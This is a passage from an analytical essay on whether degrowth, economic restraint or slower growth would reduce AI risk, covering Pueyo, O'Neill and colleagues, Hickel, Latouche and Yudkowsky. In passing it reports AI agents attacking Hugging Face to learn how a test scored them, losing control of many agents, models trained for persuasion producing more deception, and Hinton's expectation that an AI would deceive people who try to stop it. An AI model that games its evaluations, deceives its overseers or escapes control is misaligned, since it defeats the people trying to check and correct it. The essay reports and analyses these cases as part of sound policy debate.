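Parrique's contraction would last only until a country's footprint had fallen back below what ecosystems can sustain, a limit he compares to the line on a ship's hull marking its maximum safe load. The economy would then stay at about that size, a condition he calls post-growth. He sets no date for reaching it. Citizens would have to choose the contraction, though Parrique admits he can't think of many places where a politician could win an election by promising degrowth. He puts more hope in smaller measures that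 already exist somewhere, such as closing an airport, banning advertising or taxing extreme wealth.

Parrique concedes that degrowth would reduce GDP, though that is not its aim, and he accepts Susskind's description of it as a deliberate recession. He thinks it could be much better than an ordinary recession. Shorter working hours and a public job guarantee would limit unemployment, redistribution would limit inequality, and tax reform would make public services less dependent on growth. Economists have simulated such programmes for Canada and France, but no rich country has tried to shrink its economy in this way, so nobody knows whether the safeguards would work.

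Parrique also argues that if he is wrong, governments can restart the economy, but if Susskind is wrong, "it will cost us the biosphere". A restart would not undo all the harm, since people who spend years out of work lose skills, and the lost income doesn't come back. Still, an extinct species is harder to replace than a year's output. The argument is strongest for stopping particular kinds of irreversible damage, such as clearing old forests, and a government can prevent that damage without shrinking the rest of the economy.

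### Growth and environmental damage

The case for shrinking GDP rests on whether an economy can grow while doing less harm. Economists speak of relative decoupling when emissions grow more slowly than GDP, and of absolute decoupling when emissions fall while GDP grows. The relationship is:

emissions = GDP × emissions per unit of GDP

Suppose a country wants to cut its emissions by 7% a year. If GDP grows by 2% a year, emissions per unit of GDP must fall by 8.8% a year, because 0.93 ÷ 1.02 is about 0.912. If GDP shrinks by 2% a year instead, a fall of 5.1% is enough. Even then, most of the cut has to come from cleaner production. The economist Robert Pollin, who favours heavy public investment in clean energy, objected in 2018 that a 10% cut in world GDP would by itself reduce emissions by only about 10%.

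Susskind pointed to 25 countries whose emissions fell between 2005 and 2019 while their economies grew. Parrique dismisses this as one figure from an old blog post, but there is better evidence. The 2025 edition of the *Global Carbon Budget*, an annual count by an international team of scientists, found that 35 countries had cut emissions while growing their economies over the previous decade, about twice as many as in the decade before. Britain halved its emissions between 1990 and 2022 while its economy grew by almost 80%. Some of that fall came from importing goods instead of making them, but Britain's emissions including those from imports have also fallen since the mid-2000s.

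The world as a whole has achieved only relative decoupling. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. Parrique writes that global emissions rose by 3.1% a year between 2000 and 2022 and must fall by 3.4% a year to return to safe limits before 2050. His first figure is too high, at least for fossil carbon dioxide emissions, which grew by about 1.7% a year. The required reversal is still very large.

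Degrowth authors mostly accept that absolute decoupling happens but argue that it is too slow. In 2023 Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel examined 36 rich countries and found that 11 had achieved it between 2013 and 2019, counting emissions from imports. At the rates of those years, the 11 would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. That estimate is a serious objection to complacency but a poor forecast, because it assumes that countries will never decarbonise faster than they did in the 2010s. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since then. Parrique answers that electricity supplies only about a fifth of the world's final energy, and that cheap solar power doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop burning oil.

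Hickel, an economic anthropologist in Barcelona, adds that companies in a growth economy use savings from greater efficiency to produce more, which cancels part of the benefit. Economists call this the rebound effect. In *On Technology and Degrowth* (2023), he also objects to the scenarios that combine growth with a safe climate. Many of them rely on growing fuel crops, burning them in power stations and burying the carbon dioxide. He writes that the crops could take up to three times the area of India, and that if this approach fails, the world will already have emitted too much.

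The case for degrowth is stronger for environmental damage other than carbon emissions. Earth-system scientists have proposed nine planetary boundaries, including limits for fresh water, biodiversity and chemical pollution, and expect the risk of serious disruption to rise once these are crossed. Parrique cites a 2025 assessment that found humanity has crossed seven of them, with pressure growing on all seven. He accuses most economists of "carbon tunnel vision", and solar panels indeed do not stop deforestation or plastic pollution. The world now extracts more than three times as much material each year as in 1970. Rich countries can clearly grow while their carbon emissions fall, but nobody has shown that the world economy can grow indefinitely while using less land, metal and biomass.

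### Poverty and clean energy

Bruno Le Maire, then France's economy minister, argued in a debate reported by the French magazine Antidote that degrowth would mean less wealth and more poor people, or else impoverish everyone in the name of equality. Advocates of degrowth reply that they want poor countries to keep growing and only rich ones to shrink. This only partly answers the objection. The economist Max Roser has calculated that if every country had Denmark's average income and low inequality, the world economy would have to be about five times its present size, even with richer countries brought down to Denmark's level.

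Hickel would reject Denmark as the standard. He cites models in which ten billion people have decent housing, food, health care and transport while total energy use falls. The models assume advanced technology and a dramatic reduction in inequality, so they show what is physically possible but provide little evidence on whether governments could achieve it. The transition would also be hard on countries that export to rich ones. Hickel wants less fast fashion, for instance, and Bangladesh earns more than four-fifths of its export revenue from clothing. Unless rich countries paid for Bangladesh's adjustment, garment workers in Dhaka would bear part of the cost of a slowdown in Europe.

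Another objection is that replacing fossil fuels requires growth. Wind farms, power lines and heat pumps need enormous investment, and a shrinking economy has less tax revenue and less saving to pay for them. Hickel answers that a government can expand these industries while shrinking others. He argues that better trains don't require a bigger beef industry, and that engineers who now design advertising algorithms could work on renewable energy instead. Shrinking other industries would free labour and materials, but money would be harder to find. Governments can redirect private spending through taxes, but they would have to raise those taxes while voters' incomes were falling.

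### Latouche against Hickel on technology

Serge Latouche, in *Farewell to Growth* (2009), set out a nine-point programme whose last point begins "Declare a moratorium on technoscientific innovation". Society would then assess what science and technology had done so far and redirect research according to new aspirations. He wanted less toxic chemistry, more research into the environmental causes of illness, and more work on ecological farming instead of genetically modified crops. The moratorium would also cover big infrastructure projects, including motorways, high-speed railways and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France.

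Latouche did not specify how long the halt would last, but it would presumably end when the assessment was complete, so it is a true moratorium. He did not mention AI, which was not much of a public issue in 2009, but a halt to innovation in general would stop the development of new AI models, along with new vaccines, batteries and solar cells. Existing models could stay in use because they would no longer be innovations. AI research would then need approval in the assessment, and Latouche would be unsympathetic to it. His 2015 conference paper *La décroissance comme projet métapolitique* describes transhumanism, the project of overcoming human biological limits, as one outcome of a headlong flight into technology.

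It is harder to say who would enforce the moratorium. Latouche believes that only the people can legitimately set limits, ideally through direct democracy in small communities, and he discusses proposals for self-governing units of about 30,000 inhabitants. In *Do We Need a De-Growth Party?*, a section of the 2009 book, he opposes founding such a party because he thinks it would get trapped in ordinary political manoeuvring. Local democracy is a poor way to stop technological research, though it might suit a decision about a local incinerator, because a town that votes against AI has no authority over a laboratory in California. Latouche recognises some of the difficulty and quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who wondered how a society could control the expansion of knowledge without setting up an intellectual dictatorship.

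Hickel takes almost the opposite view. He writes that degrowth scholarship "embraces technological change and efficiency improvements" as long as they are feasible in practice, ecologically coherent and socially just. He also objects to equating growth with innovation. GDP counts $100 worth of tear gas the same as $100 worth of health care, and a society can invent better insulation without producing more of everything. He points out that even the stable scenarios of *The Limits to Growth* applied every available technical improvement before limiting output.

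Hickel wants to shrink production that is destructive and not very necessary: sport utility vehicles, private jets, mansions, arms, industrial beef, cruises and most air travel. AI is not on the list. His three conditions would probably allow a model that helps design batteries but exclude one that targets advertisements. Some of his other measures would affect AI indirectly. Cutting arms production would restrict autonomous weapons, which a moratorium on generative AI would not cover. Cutting advertising would remove much of the money Google and Meta spend on AI. But a laboratory with public funding and a modest supply of electricity could still train more dangerous systems under Hickel's version of degrowth.

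The activist Max Wilbert compared the two statements in his newsletter *Biocentric* and concluded that degrowth had become too timid. He accuses Hickel of making excuses for technology and objects even to the high-speed train pictured in Hickel's article, because making it requires mines and coal-fired smelters. Wilbert lists AI among the existential threats that technological progress has produced. He wants "a programmatic rejection of technological development" and compares it to the Butlerian jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. This would stop AI, but it would also stop the electric trains and solar panels that most environmentalists are counting on, which Wilbert accepts.

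Wilbert is right that the prominent voices have changed, but the movement still disagrees about technology. Robra and Becker (2022), in *It's time for a more nuanced discussion around Science, Technology, and Innovation*, complain of romantic longing for a technological past, and sometimes technophobia, among their fellow degrowth scholars. *Science, Technology and Innovation for a Post-growth Society* (2025) finds that many degrowth studies don't engage critically with technology, and quotes Hickel's article as an example. The generations have also quarrelled in public. Parrique (2025), in *Réponse à Serge Latouche*, reports that Latouche has accused him of distorting degrowth. Whether degrowth would stop AI therefore depends on which version of degrowth is meant.

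### Giving up whole fields of research

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed a narrower halt than Latouche's in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, because all three might produce things that can copy themselves. A small group with the right knowledge might release an engineered organism that spreads by itself, whereas a nuclear weapon explodes only once and requires rare materials and a large installation.

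Joy proposed relinquishment, in which humanity would stop developing technologies that are too dangerous by giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Scientists and engineers would take an oath not to work on these technologies, and countries would verify one another's compliance, as they try to do with weapons. He proposed no end date, so this was a ban rather than a pause. It would have stopped advanced AI but left most of the economy alone. But Joy connected the danger with growth, and thought people needed outlets for their creativity beyond a culture of perpetual economic growth.

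The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground. He favoured giving up only specific dangerous applications, such as machines that can reproduce in the wild. Joy's best example, biological weapons, supports both of them. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

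In January 2024, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum writing as H.F. went further than Joy. H.F. imagined a world in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years and either never develop artificial general intelligence or ban it. In that world, narrower AI hardly advances beyond its present level, nobody extends human life much or uploads a mind to a computer, and everyone dies within about a century of being born. H.F. asked why people could not accept the human condition, arguing that the surest protection against a hostile AI is never to build one. The post set aside the question of whether AI could be stopped.

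Readers took up the idea, and by 15 January H.F. had added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic, and that even a long pause on AI might not be feasible. H.F. did not say that a world without further technological progress would be bad, although one commenter had pointed to estimates of how much value a long and populous future could contain. The philosopher Toby Ord had already argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that a permanent freeze on technology would probably itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could.

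### Expansion beyond Earth

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wants people to give up colonising space. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that settlements on other worlds would create new dangers and do little about existing ones. A colony able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Distant settlements might develop technologies that people on Earth had agreed to restrict, and conflict between worlds could be harder to contain than conflict between countries. He would keep Earth-observation satellites and strengthen arms control in orbit. States would agree to these measures by treaty, and the restraint would have no planned end.

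Advocates of space settlement such as Elon Musk see a second home for humanity as insurance against disaster on Earth. This is reasonable for an asteroid impact, but much less so for a war between Earth and the colony or for a superintelligent AI that could follow people to Mars. Deudney's proposal would require giving up little for now, because nobody is close to building a colony that could survive without supplies from Earth. It would not affect AI development on Earth.

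Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill have a different reason to delay settlement. They propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, having made itself safe from extinction, works out what kind of future would be good before doing anything irreversible. Settling other star systems is a prime example of an irreversible step, because the first settlers might fix the values of a whole region of space and nobody on Earth could call them back. The reflection has no set length and could last for centuries, which is short on the timescales these philosophers consider. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying settlement by more than 10 million years.

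Ordinary life, including science and economic growth, would continue during the reflection, and much AI research could too. Building a superintelligence able to make irreversible decisions for everyone would have to wait, and Ord counts AI among the dangers that humanity must control before it is safe enough to reflect. Neither he nor MacAskill has designed an institution to enforce the wait, and MacAskill doubts that a full long reflection will happen. The economist Robin Hanson opposes the idea. He argued in 2021 that stopping every group from leaving would take something close to a world government, and that a government with that much power might never allow the reflection to end.

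## The argument that the growth economy is the source of AI risk

Most proposals to halt growth would affect AI only as a side effect. A few authors connect the two directly and argue that AI is dangerous because a growth economy is building it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a competitive market, the firms that grow fastest survive.
2. AI built by such firms will serve growth.
3. Growth pursued without limit harms people and ecosystems.
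4. Restraining AI without changing the economy therefore leaves the cause of the danger in place.

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo worked out the mechanism behind this argument in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, a group of mostly ecological economists, returned to the subject in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). A looser version of the argument, about capitalism more than growth, is better known than either paper.

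### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang popularized the looser version in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed. The essay starts with Elon Musk's example, reprinted in *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), of an AI that has the harmless job of picking strawberries and keeps redesigning itself to do it better. Musk feared that it would eventually cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that companies already pursue a single goal in this way, and that technology billionaires had imagined a monster resembling themselves.

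In a 2021 interview, excerpted in the blog post *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, Chiang asked how much anyone would fear a new technology if the world were run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would worry much less, because most of what they fear is companies using technology to cut costs and staff. He added that this would not make all technology harmless.

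This is convincing about jobs, but a Danish welfare state gives no protection against an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Chiang finds the second danger implausible. In a *New Yorker* essay summarised in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that programs are unlikely to keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely. His view of capitalism therefore rests partly on a separate prediction about AI. That prediction looks less certain now that AI companies report using their models to build the next ones.

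The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, answered the BuzzFeed essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He argued that evolution optimises for reproduction, markets for money and politics for electability, and that all of them neglect other things people value. A superintelligent AI would probably be another such process, so its resemblance to a corporation doesn't show that it is imaginary. Fusion power plants resemble stars, but that doesn't prove they can't be built. Alexander is right about the logic, but several of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's point that capitalism is dangerous, which could be true even if AI is dangerous too.

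Growth critics also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In September 2025, Hinton predicted that the rich would replace workers with AI, increasing profits enormously while most people lost out. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said, according to Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*. O'Neill and his co-authors use this quotation to support the claim that the real danger may be capitalism and not AI, but Hinton was talking about jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that December that he separately puts the chance that superintelligent AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, and that he expects an AI to deceive anyone it believes is trying to stop it from completing its tasks. An AI could deceive people for this reason whoever owned it.

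Hinton does think competition makes matters worse. In a talk described in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he compared the race between AI companies to human evolution, in which competition between groups made people loyal to their own side and nasty to the other. He expects the race to produce beings that are not nice to us. He said someone with stock options would build one huge computer and get on with it, whereas someone interested in the future of humanity would try many ways of making an AI that cares about people. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that language models are not beings but interactive fiction trained to predict what real beings would say. Pueyo's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it doesn't require machines to have feelings or even bad intentions.

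### Pueyo's thought experiment

Pueyo begins by assuming that the usual technical problem has been solved, so that when superintelligence arrives, it reliably pursues the goals its makers give it. He also assumes a world of neoliberal policy, by which he means that governments create and support markets but otherwise do not intervene. In this world, advanced technology removes most practical obstacles to whatever firms try to do.

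Firms finance much of their growth from retained earnings, the money they keep after paying everyone else. Those that keep more can expand faster, and over time they make up more of the economy. Pueyo compares this to natural selection, which also needs nobody to plan it. A manager may care about employees or forests, but a firm that acts on such concerns at the expense of its earnings loses ground to one that doesn't. He writes the retained earnings of all firms together as:

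RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

- **RE** is retained earnings over a period such as a year.
- **F** is the production function, which gives the value of what firms produce from their inputs. It also depends on environmental conditions, such as the climate.
- **R** is natural resources.
- **L** is labour.
- **K** is capital, including intelligent machines.
- **w** is wages.
- **i** is the return on capital, such as dividends and interest, that firms pay to households.
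- **δ** (delta) is depreciation, the value that capital loses through wear and obsolescence.
- **g** is net taxes, meaning taxes minus what firms receive from governments.

R, L, K, w, i and δ are each a list of values, since there are many kinds of resources, workers and machines. The product w·L multiplies each wage by the amount of that kind of labour and adds up the results. Payments between firms cancel out in the total.

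Suppose two firms each own capital worth 200 and produce output worth 100 a year. The first pays 60 in wages, 10 in dividends and interest, and 5 in taxes, and its capital depreciates by 15. It retains 100 − 60 − (10 + 15) − 5 = 10. If it reinvests all of this and everything else grows in proportion, it grows by 5% a year. The second firm is identical but pays 50 in wages, so it retains 20 and grows by 10% a year. After 20 years it is about two and a half times as large as the first, and most of the two firms' workers earn the lower wage. The first firm would also have grown by 10% a year if it had kept wages at 60 but paid nothing to shareholders and lenders.

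Pueyo then asks what would happen to each term if there were few political or technical limits. He expects wages to fall to what workers need to survive and keep working. AI would help firms manipulate people into wanting more goods, and therefore into working longer. It would also help firms make employees identify with them, so that they work for reasons other than pay. Wages would fall to zero if machines could do everything more cheaply, but he doesn't assume they could, because machines need scarce metals, while people are made of common elements that nature recycles. Simple jobs might therefore remain, while senior managers would lose theirs to AI systems that make better decisions. Hinton has a similar view of today's AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that he believes their investments can make money only by replacing human labour.

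Selection would also reduce dividends. A firm with human shareholders has to give them some of its earnings, so a firm owned by other firms, or by nobody, would outgrow it. Pueyo thinks selection could reduce payments to households to zero. He is less definite about taxes. Under the equation, firms have the same reason to resist taxes as wages, and in his scenario governments compete in a global market, which weakens their position. But he writes only that governments and firms would negotiate the amount, presumably because firms would still want some services, such as policing.

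Pueyo argues that firms could grow without human customers, even if people had no wages or dividends to spend, because firms would buy from one another. A mining company would sell metal to a robot maker, which would sell robots to the mining company. Each AI system would be doing what its makers intended, which was to increase its own firm's earnings. The damage would come from the rule that determines which firms expand, and no programmer wrote that rule.

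The environment would also suffer. Superintelligence might make firms extremely efficient, but Pueyo expects an extreme rebound effect because firms would still maximise growth. Even unlimited clean energy from nuclear fusion would eventually overheat the planet, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. This limit is remote at present rates of growth. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight in roughly 140 years, enough to warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added so far. At 30% a year, a rate some economists consider possible with advanced AI, it would take about 16 years.

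GDP might continue to grow after that through online services, but Pueyo doubts that people would benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that in an astronomically rich economy, even a minute share of income would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that if most of the growth were virtual while land and food stayed scarce, firms would outbid people for land and food, and such a share would buy very little food.

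Pueyo finds some hope in the idea that owners and managers would lose too, because it gives the most powerful people a selfish reason to want a different economy. He has turned out to be half right, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now say publicly that AI needs pacing but don't say the same of economic growth. Dario Amodei still looks forward to faster growth.

### What Pueyo would change

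Governments might keep competition and make sure that people get a share of the proceeds. Pueyo is sceptical because markets have already taken over much of the power that governments would need. He also compares people who live on the profits of firms more intelligent than themselves to parasites, which in nature tend to die young and survive as a species by breeding fast. This comparison is weak because pensioners also live partly on the profits of companies they don't run, and courts and votes protect them. The comparison works only if courts and elections have already lost their power, which is what he needs to show.

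He also doubted that governments could prohibit dangerous features of AI, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2015 that nobody knew how to write such a regulation. That objection is somewhat weaker now, because the European Union has since adopted an AI Act that uses training compute to identify the most powerful models, and Russell signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

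Pueyo proposes changing which firms selection favours. One tool is the common good balance sheet, promoted by the Austrian writer Christian Felber, which scores a firm's social and environmental performance. Ideally, independent auditors would check the scores, and customers, banks and governments would prefer firms that score well. The firm that paid 60 in wages might then win more orders than the firm that paid 50. Pueyo suggests adding a score for the danger of the software a firm makes or uses. He also thinks weaker competition might slow technological change and make it easier to manage.

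### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues apply the argument to present-day AI. They argue that the economy itself serves neither human wellbeing nor the environment very well, which they call the economic alignment problem, and that AI systems developed within it are therefore unlikely to do so either. They fear that an AI trained to pursue endless growth could come to treat people as resources for its own expansion.

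Their first remedy is satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough while staying within limits, instead of maximising any one quantity. They would define the limits with the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner edge marks the minimum people need in areas such as health, education and energy, and its outer edge marks the planetary boundaries. They argue that an AI told to bring everyone into the Doughnut is less likely to cause a disaster than one told to maximise GDP.

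That is plausible, but AI companies do neither. They train models to predict text, satisfy users and pass tests, not to raise GDP. Satisficing also doesn't guarantee restraint. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, and might go on using resources to check. A limit on resource use would help, provided the AI couldn't tamper with how its use was measured. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test scored them, and an agent scored on Doughnut indicators might try to manipulate those indicators.

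The next set of proposals would limit physical inputs. Resource caps set a maximum for energy or material use, such as the electricity that data centres may consume. A compute budget does the same for computation. Taxes on environmental damage would set no maximum but would raise the price, so people would use the most resource-intensive AI only where the benefits were large enough. A cap addresses the rebound effect directly, because total use can't exceed it however efficient the machines become.

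These limits would control AI's capabilities much less reliably. In O'Neill and colleagues' own data, the size of the smallest model that could score above 60% on a broad test of knowledge halved about every 3.3 months between April 2022 and April 2024. That estimate rests on only five models, and a smaller model doesn't always take less compute to train, but the direction is clear. A compute budget that kept emissions constant would allow more capable models every year. To hold capabilities constant, a government would have to keep lowering the budget, which would amount to an AI pause.

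O'Neill and colleagues also want to change who owns AI. They would treat it as a commons, governed by many bodies at different levels, and suggest turning the leading laboratories into non-profits with collective ownership. Because AI affects everyone, not only its makers' employees, they see a strong case for nationalising its development or moving it to an international institution modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They support public control by quoting Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who thinks it insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to take over partly to keep America ahead of China, so the kind of nationalisation he proposed would remove the profit motive without ending the race between the two countries.

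Their last proposal is the most useful for safety. They favour tool-like AI, meaning specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, over agents that make decisions on people's behalf. They draw on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it. OpenAI could not have lost control of a thousand agents if it had built only tools. But a government could adopt this rule without giving up growth. The growth economy is mainly an obstacle to it, because customers pay well for software that does a whole job unsupervised.

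The paper's argument is conceptual. Its statistics cover the speed of AI progress, forecasts of GDP and the kinds of jobs exposed to automation. It concludes that the risks would probably be much lower in a post-growth economy, but it doesn't measure how far they would fall, and no such economy exists for comparison.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is roughly true of ordinary markets but fits the AI industry awkwardly. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024, according to *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025), yet it has been one of the fastest-growing companies in the world. It grew on investors' money, which Pueyo's equation leaves out. Growth critics can reply that investors financed it because they expected large profits later, so selection still worked, but on expected profits. That reply saves the premise but weakens the prediction about dividends,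 since investors in AI companies want to be paid eventually. Pueyo's outcome would also need years of selection among firms after superintelligence arrived, and many AI researchers expect the decisive events sooner.

There is some experimental evidence for the second premise. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people, who compared two versions of each text and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning texts and, in a second variant, also on the audience's reasons. In nine out of ten comparisons, the trained models produced more harmful content, such as false product claims or disinformation, even when instructed to stay truthful. The exception was one model's social media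 posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

The increases were mostly small in absolute terms. With the second method, the share of misleading sales pitches by Meta's Llama model rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. The largest change was in social media posts by Alibaba's Qwen model, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading although they hardly won more customers, so greater success does not fully explain the deception. The election results weaken the case for blaming profit or growth. Candidates compete for votes, as they still would in a post-growth democracy, and disinformation in their statements rose by about a quarter.

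States race as well. The Soviet Union had no capitalists and built nuclear weapons as fast as it could. Growth critics can fairly answer that the Soviet Union was obsessed with growth too, but fear of the United States would have been reason enough to build the bomb. Non-profit status hasn't prevented racing either. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-seeking subsidiary in 2019 because it couldn't raise enough in donations to pay for computing power. O'Neill and colleagues could take this as evidence for their view, since the surrounding economy pushed a non-profit to seek profit. But it also suggests a problem with their proposal, because a converted laboratory would face the same pressure unless every serious competitor converted at the same time.

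A more basic difficulty is that a misaligned system could arise in any economy. Pueyo excludes this danger by assuming that AI does what its makers want, although he notes that his scenario could turn into something closer to the hostile superintelligence other authors describe. In Paul Christiano's account, AI systems learn to seek high scores because developers train them by rewarding high scores. A public laboratory in a steady-state economy might use the same method and get the same result, though it would probably have more time to notice because no competitor would be about to overtake it. According to Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton warned that a profit-driven arms race may be speeding up the danger. This is easier to defend than the claim that profit creates the danger.

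The third premise is the least controversial as worded, because it covers only growth "without limit". The AI industry provides recent examples of the harm. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that Google's emissions rose by nearly 50% between 2019 and 2023 and Meta's by 66% between 2021 and 2023, while technology companies were promising to become carbon neutral. They also cite data workers in countries such as Kenya and India who earn $1.46 an hour. But an economy can grow with minimum wages and limits on emissions, as those of most rich countries have. The premise therefore supports setting limits, a weaker conclusion than giving up growth.

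### The problem of timing

Pueyo writes that his reforms will work only if they come before a possible point of no return, which could arrive well before superintelligence. He argues that taking power back from markets gets harder as people depend more on computers and firms get better at shaping what people want. In a 2012–13 survey, the typical expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, so when Pueyo was writing, there seemed to be a generation left to make the reforms.

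There may now be much less time. O'Neill and colleagues report that in 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the first general AI system in 2062, and that by April 2026 the forecast had moved to 2032. Christiano thinks superintelligence could come within a year if nobody slows down. No rich country has begun the transition that Pueyo describes, and even Parrique doubts that many electorates would vote for degrowth. If the short forecasts are right, an economic transformation would almost certainly come too late to prevent the danger.

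Growth critics could reply that the forecasts may be wrong, as forecasts of AI often have been, and that a slower arrival would leave time for reform. They could also argue that economies can change quickly in an emergency. The United States stopped making civilian cars about two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But that was a wartime order, and it redirected production without reducing it. The critics' best reply is that the reforms needn't all come at once. A government could restrict autonomous agents or take a controlling share in an AI company within a year or two, and leave working hours and the tax system for later. But those early measures would be AI policy, and a supporter of growth could vote for them too.

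### Opposition or supplement

Chiang's version can be a reason to oppose an AI pause. If fear of AI is really fear of capitalism, a moratorium would address the wrong problem, and campaigning for one would divert attention from the more important goal of a welfare state. This follows only if AI has no serious dangers of its own, and Chiang's comparison with capitalism can't establish that.

The other two versions are better read as supplements to a moratorium. O'Neill and colleagues include no moratorium in their list of policies, but they write that the existential risk from AI could be greater than that from climate change, and nothing in their argument counts against a pause to gain time. Pueyo doubts that prohibitions are enough, but that doesn't mean he thinks they are useless. His argument even helps the case for a compulsory pause, because a rule that binds every firm takes away the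 careless firm's advantage. If any firm that holds back loses ground in the market, a company can't be expected to stop alone for long, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks may be close to the longest that one firm can sustain.

Most successful regulation leaves the underlying cause in place, as the fourth step of the argument says a pause would. Growing, profit-seeking companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and a 1987 international treaty began to phase them out without changing the economic system. Growth critics can answer that manufacturers had substitutes to sell, whereas nothing would replace the revenue expected from more capable AI. The pressure to weaken an AI pause would therefore be much stronger and would last as long as the pause. O'Neill and colleagues' ownership reforms might reduce that pressure, since a laboratory with no shareholders has less to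 gain from ending the pause early.

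## Whether slowing everything lowers the risk of catastrophe

Even if growth does not cause AI risk, slowing the whole economy might reduce that risk by giving people more time to prepare. It might also increase the total danger, because humanity would live longer with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses before finding protection against them. The debate is mostly about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of wellbeing.

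### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. While countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, every year brings some chance of a war by accident or miscalculation, and two years bring roughly twice the chance. Transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as the arrival of a new technology, and ends when the change is complete. *Securing posterity*, in Works in Progress, recounts that some physicists worried before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That danger was limited to the morning of the test, and postponing the test by a year would not have changed it, though the physicists would have had longer to check their calculations.

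Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared a transition to a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He then imagined a lever that speeds up or slows down all large-scale development, including technology, the economy and world politics, but doesn't change how fast people think, talk or age. Someone worried about state risk should speed development up, provided that safer technology lies ahead, while someone worried about transition risk might slow it down to give the world longer to think about each new technology before it arrives.

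Bostrom considered state risk fairly low. He thought a catastrophe would be very unlikely during a ten-year freeze on technology, and that the extra decade might allow valuable preparation for later dangers. His thought experiment therefore mildly supports slowing down, as long as people use the time. However, he thought the order in which technologies arrive was more important, and the lever can't change that order.

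AI carries both transition risks and state risks. The first superintelligence might escape control soon after someone builds it, which would be a transition risk. Running thousands of AI agents that might attack other computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, is a state risk for as long as they are in use.

### Yudkowsky's argument for slower growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2013 that slower economic growth would probably improve the odds of a good outcome from AI. He had long regarded growth as a huge benefit to humanity, and still did, except for its effect on AI.

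Yudkowsky's argument depends on how well research divides among many people. A hundred people can finish parallel work much sooner than one, because they can do it at the same time. Adding people hardly speeds up serial work, because each step needs an insight from the step before. Yudkowsky expected safe AI to require deep mathematical theory, developed mostly in series. He thought people could build unsafe AI by combining many separate pieces, and that unsafe AI would also benefit more from raw computing power. A richer world has more researchers and computers, so by his argument it would speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI.

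Suppose that safety needs 20 years of serial work however many people join in, and that building dangerous AI needs 300 person-years that any number of people can share. With 10 people on the second project, dangerous AI arrives after 30 years and safety is ready first. If growth pays for 20 people, dangerous AI arrives after 15 years and safety is five years late. (These numbers are invented.)

Yudkowsky wanted the default date for dangerous AI to be 2055 instead of 2035. He asked whether a conscientious person should help the economy grow when given the opportunity, and he felt reluctant to promote even his own ideas for raising a country's growth rate. He did not propose a campaign against growth, and he thought one would achieve very little.

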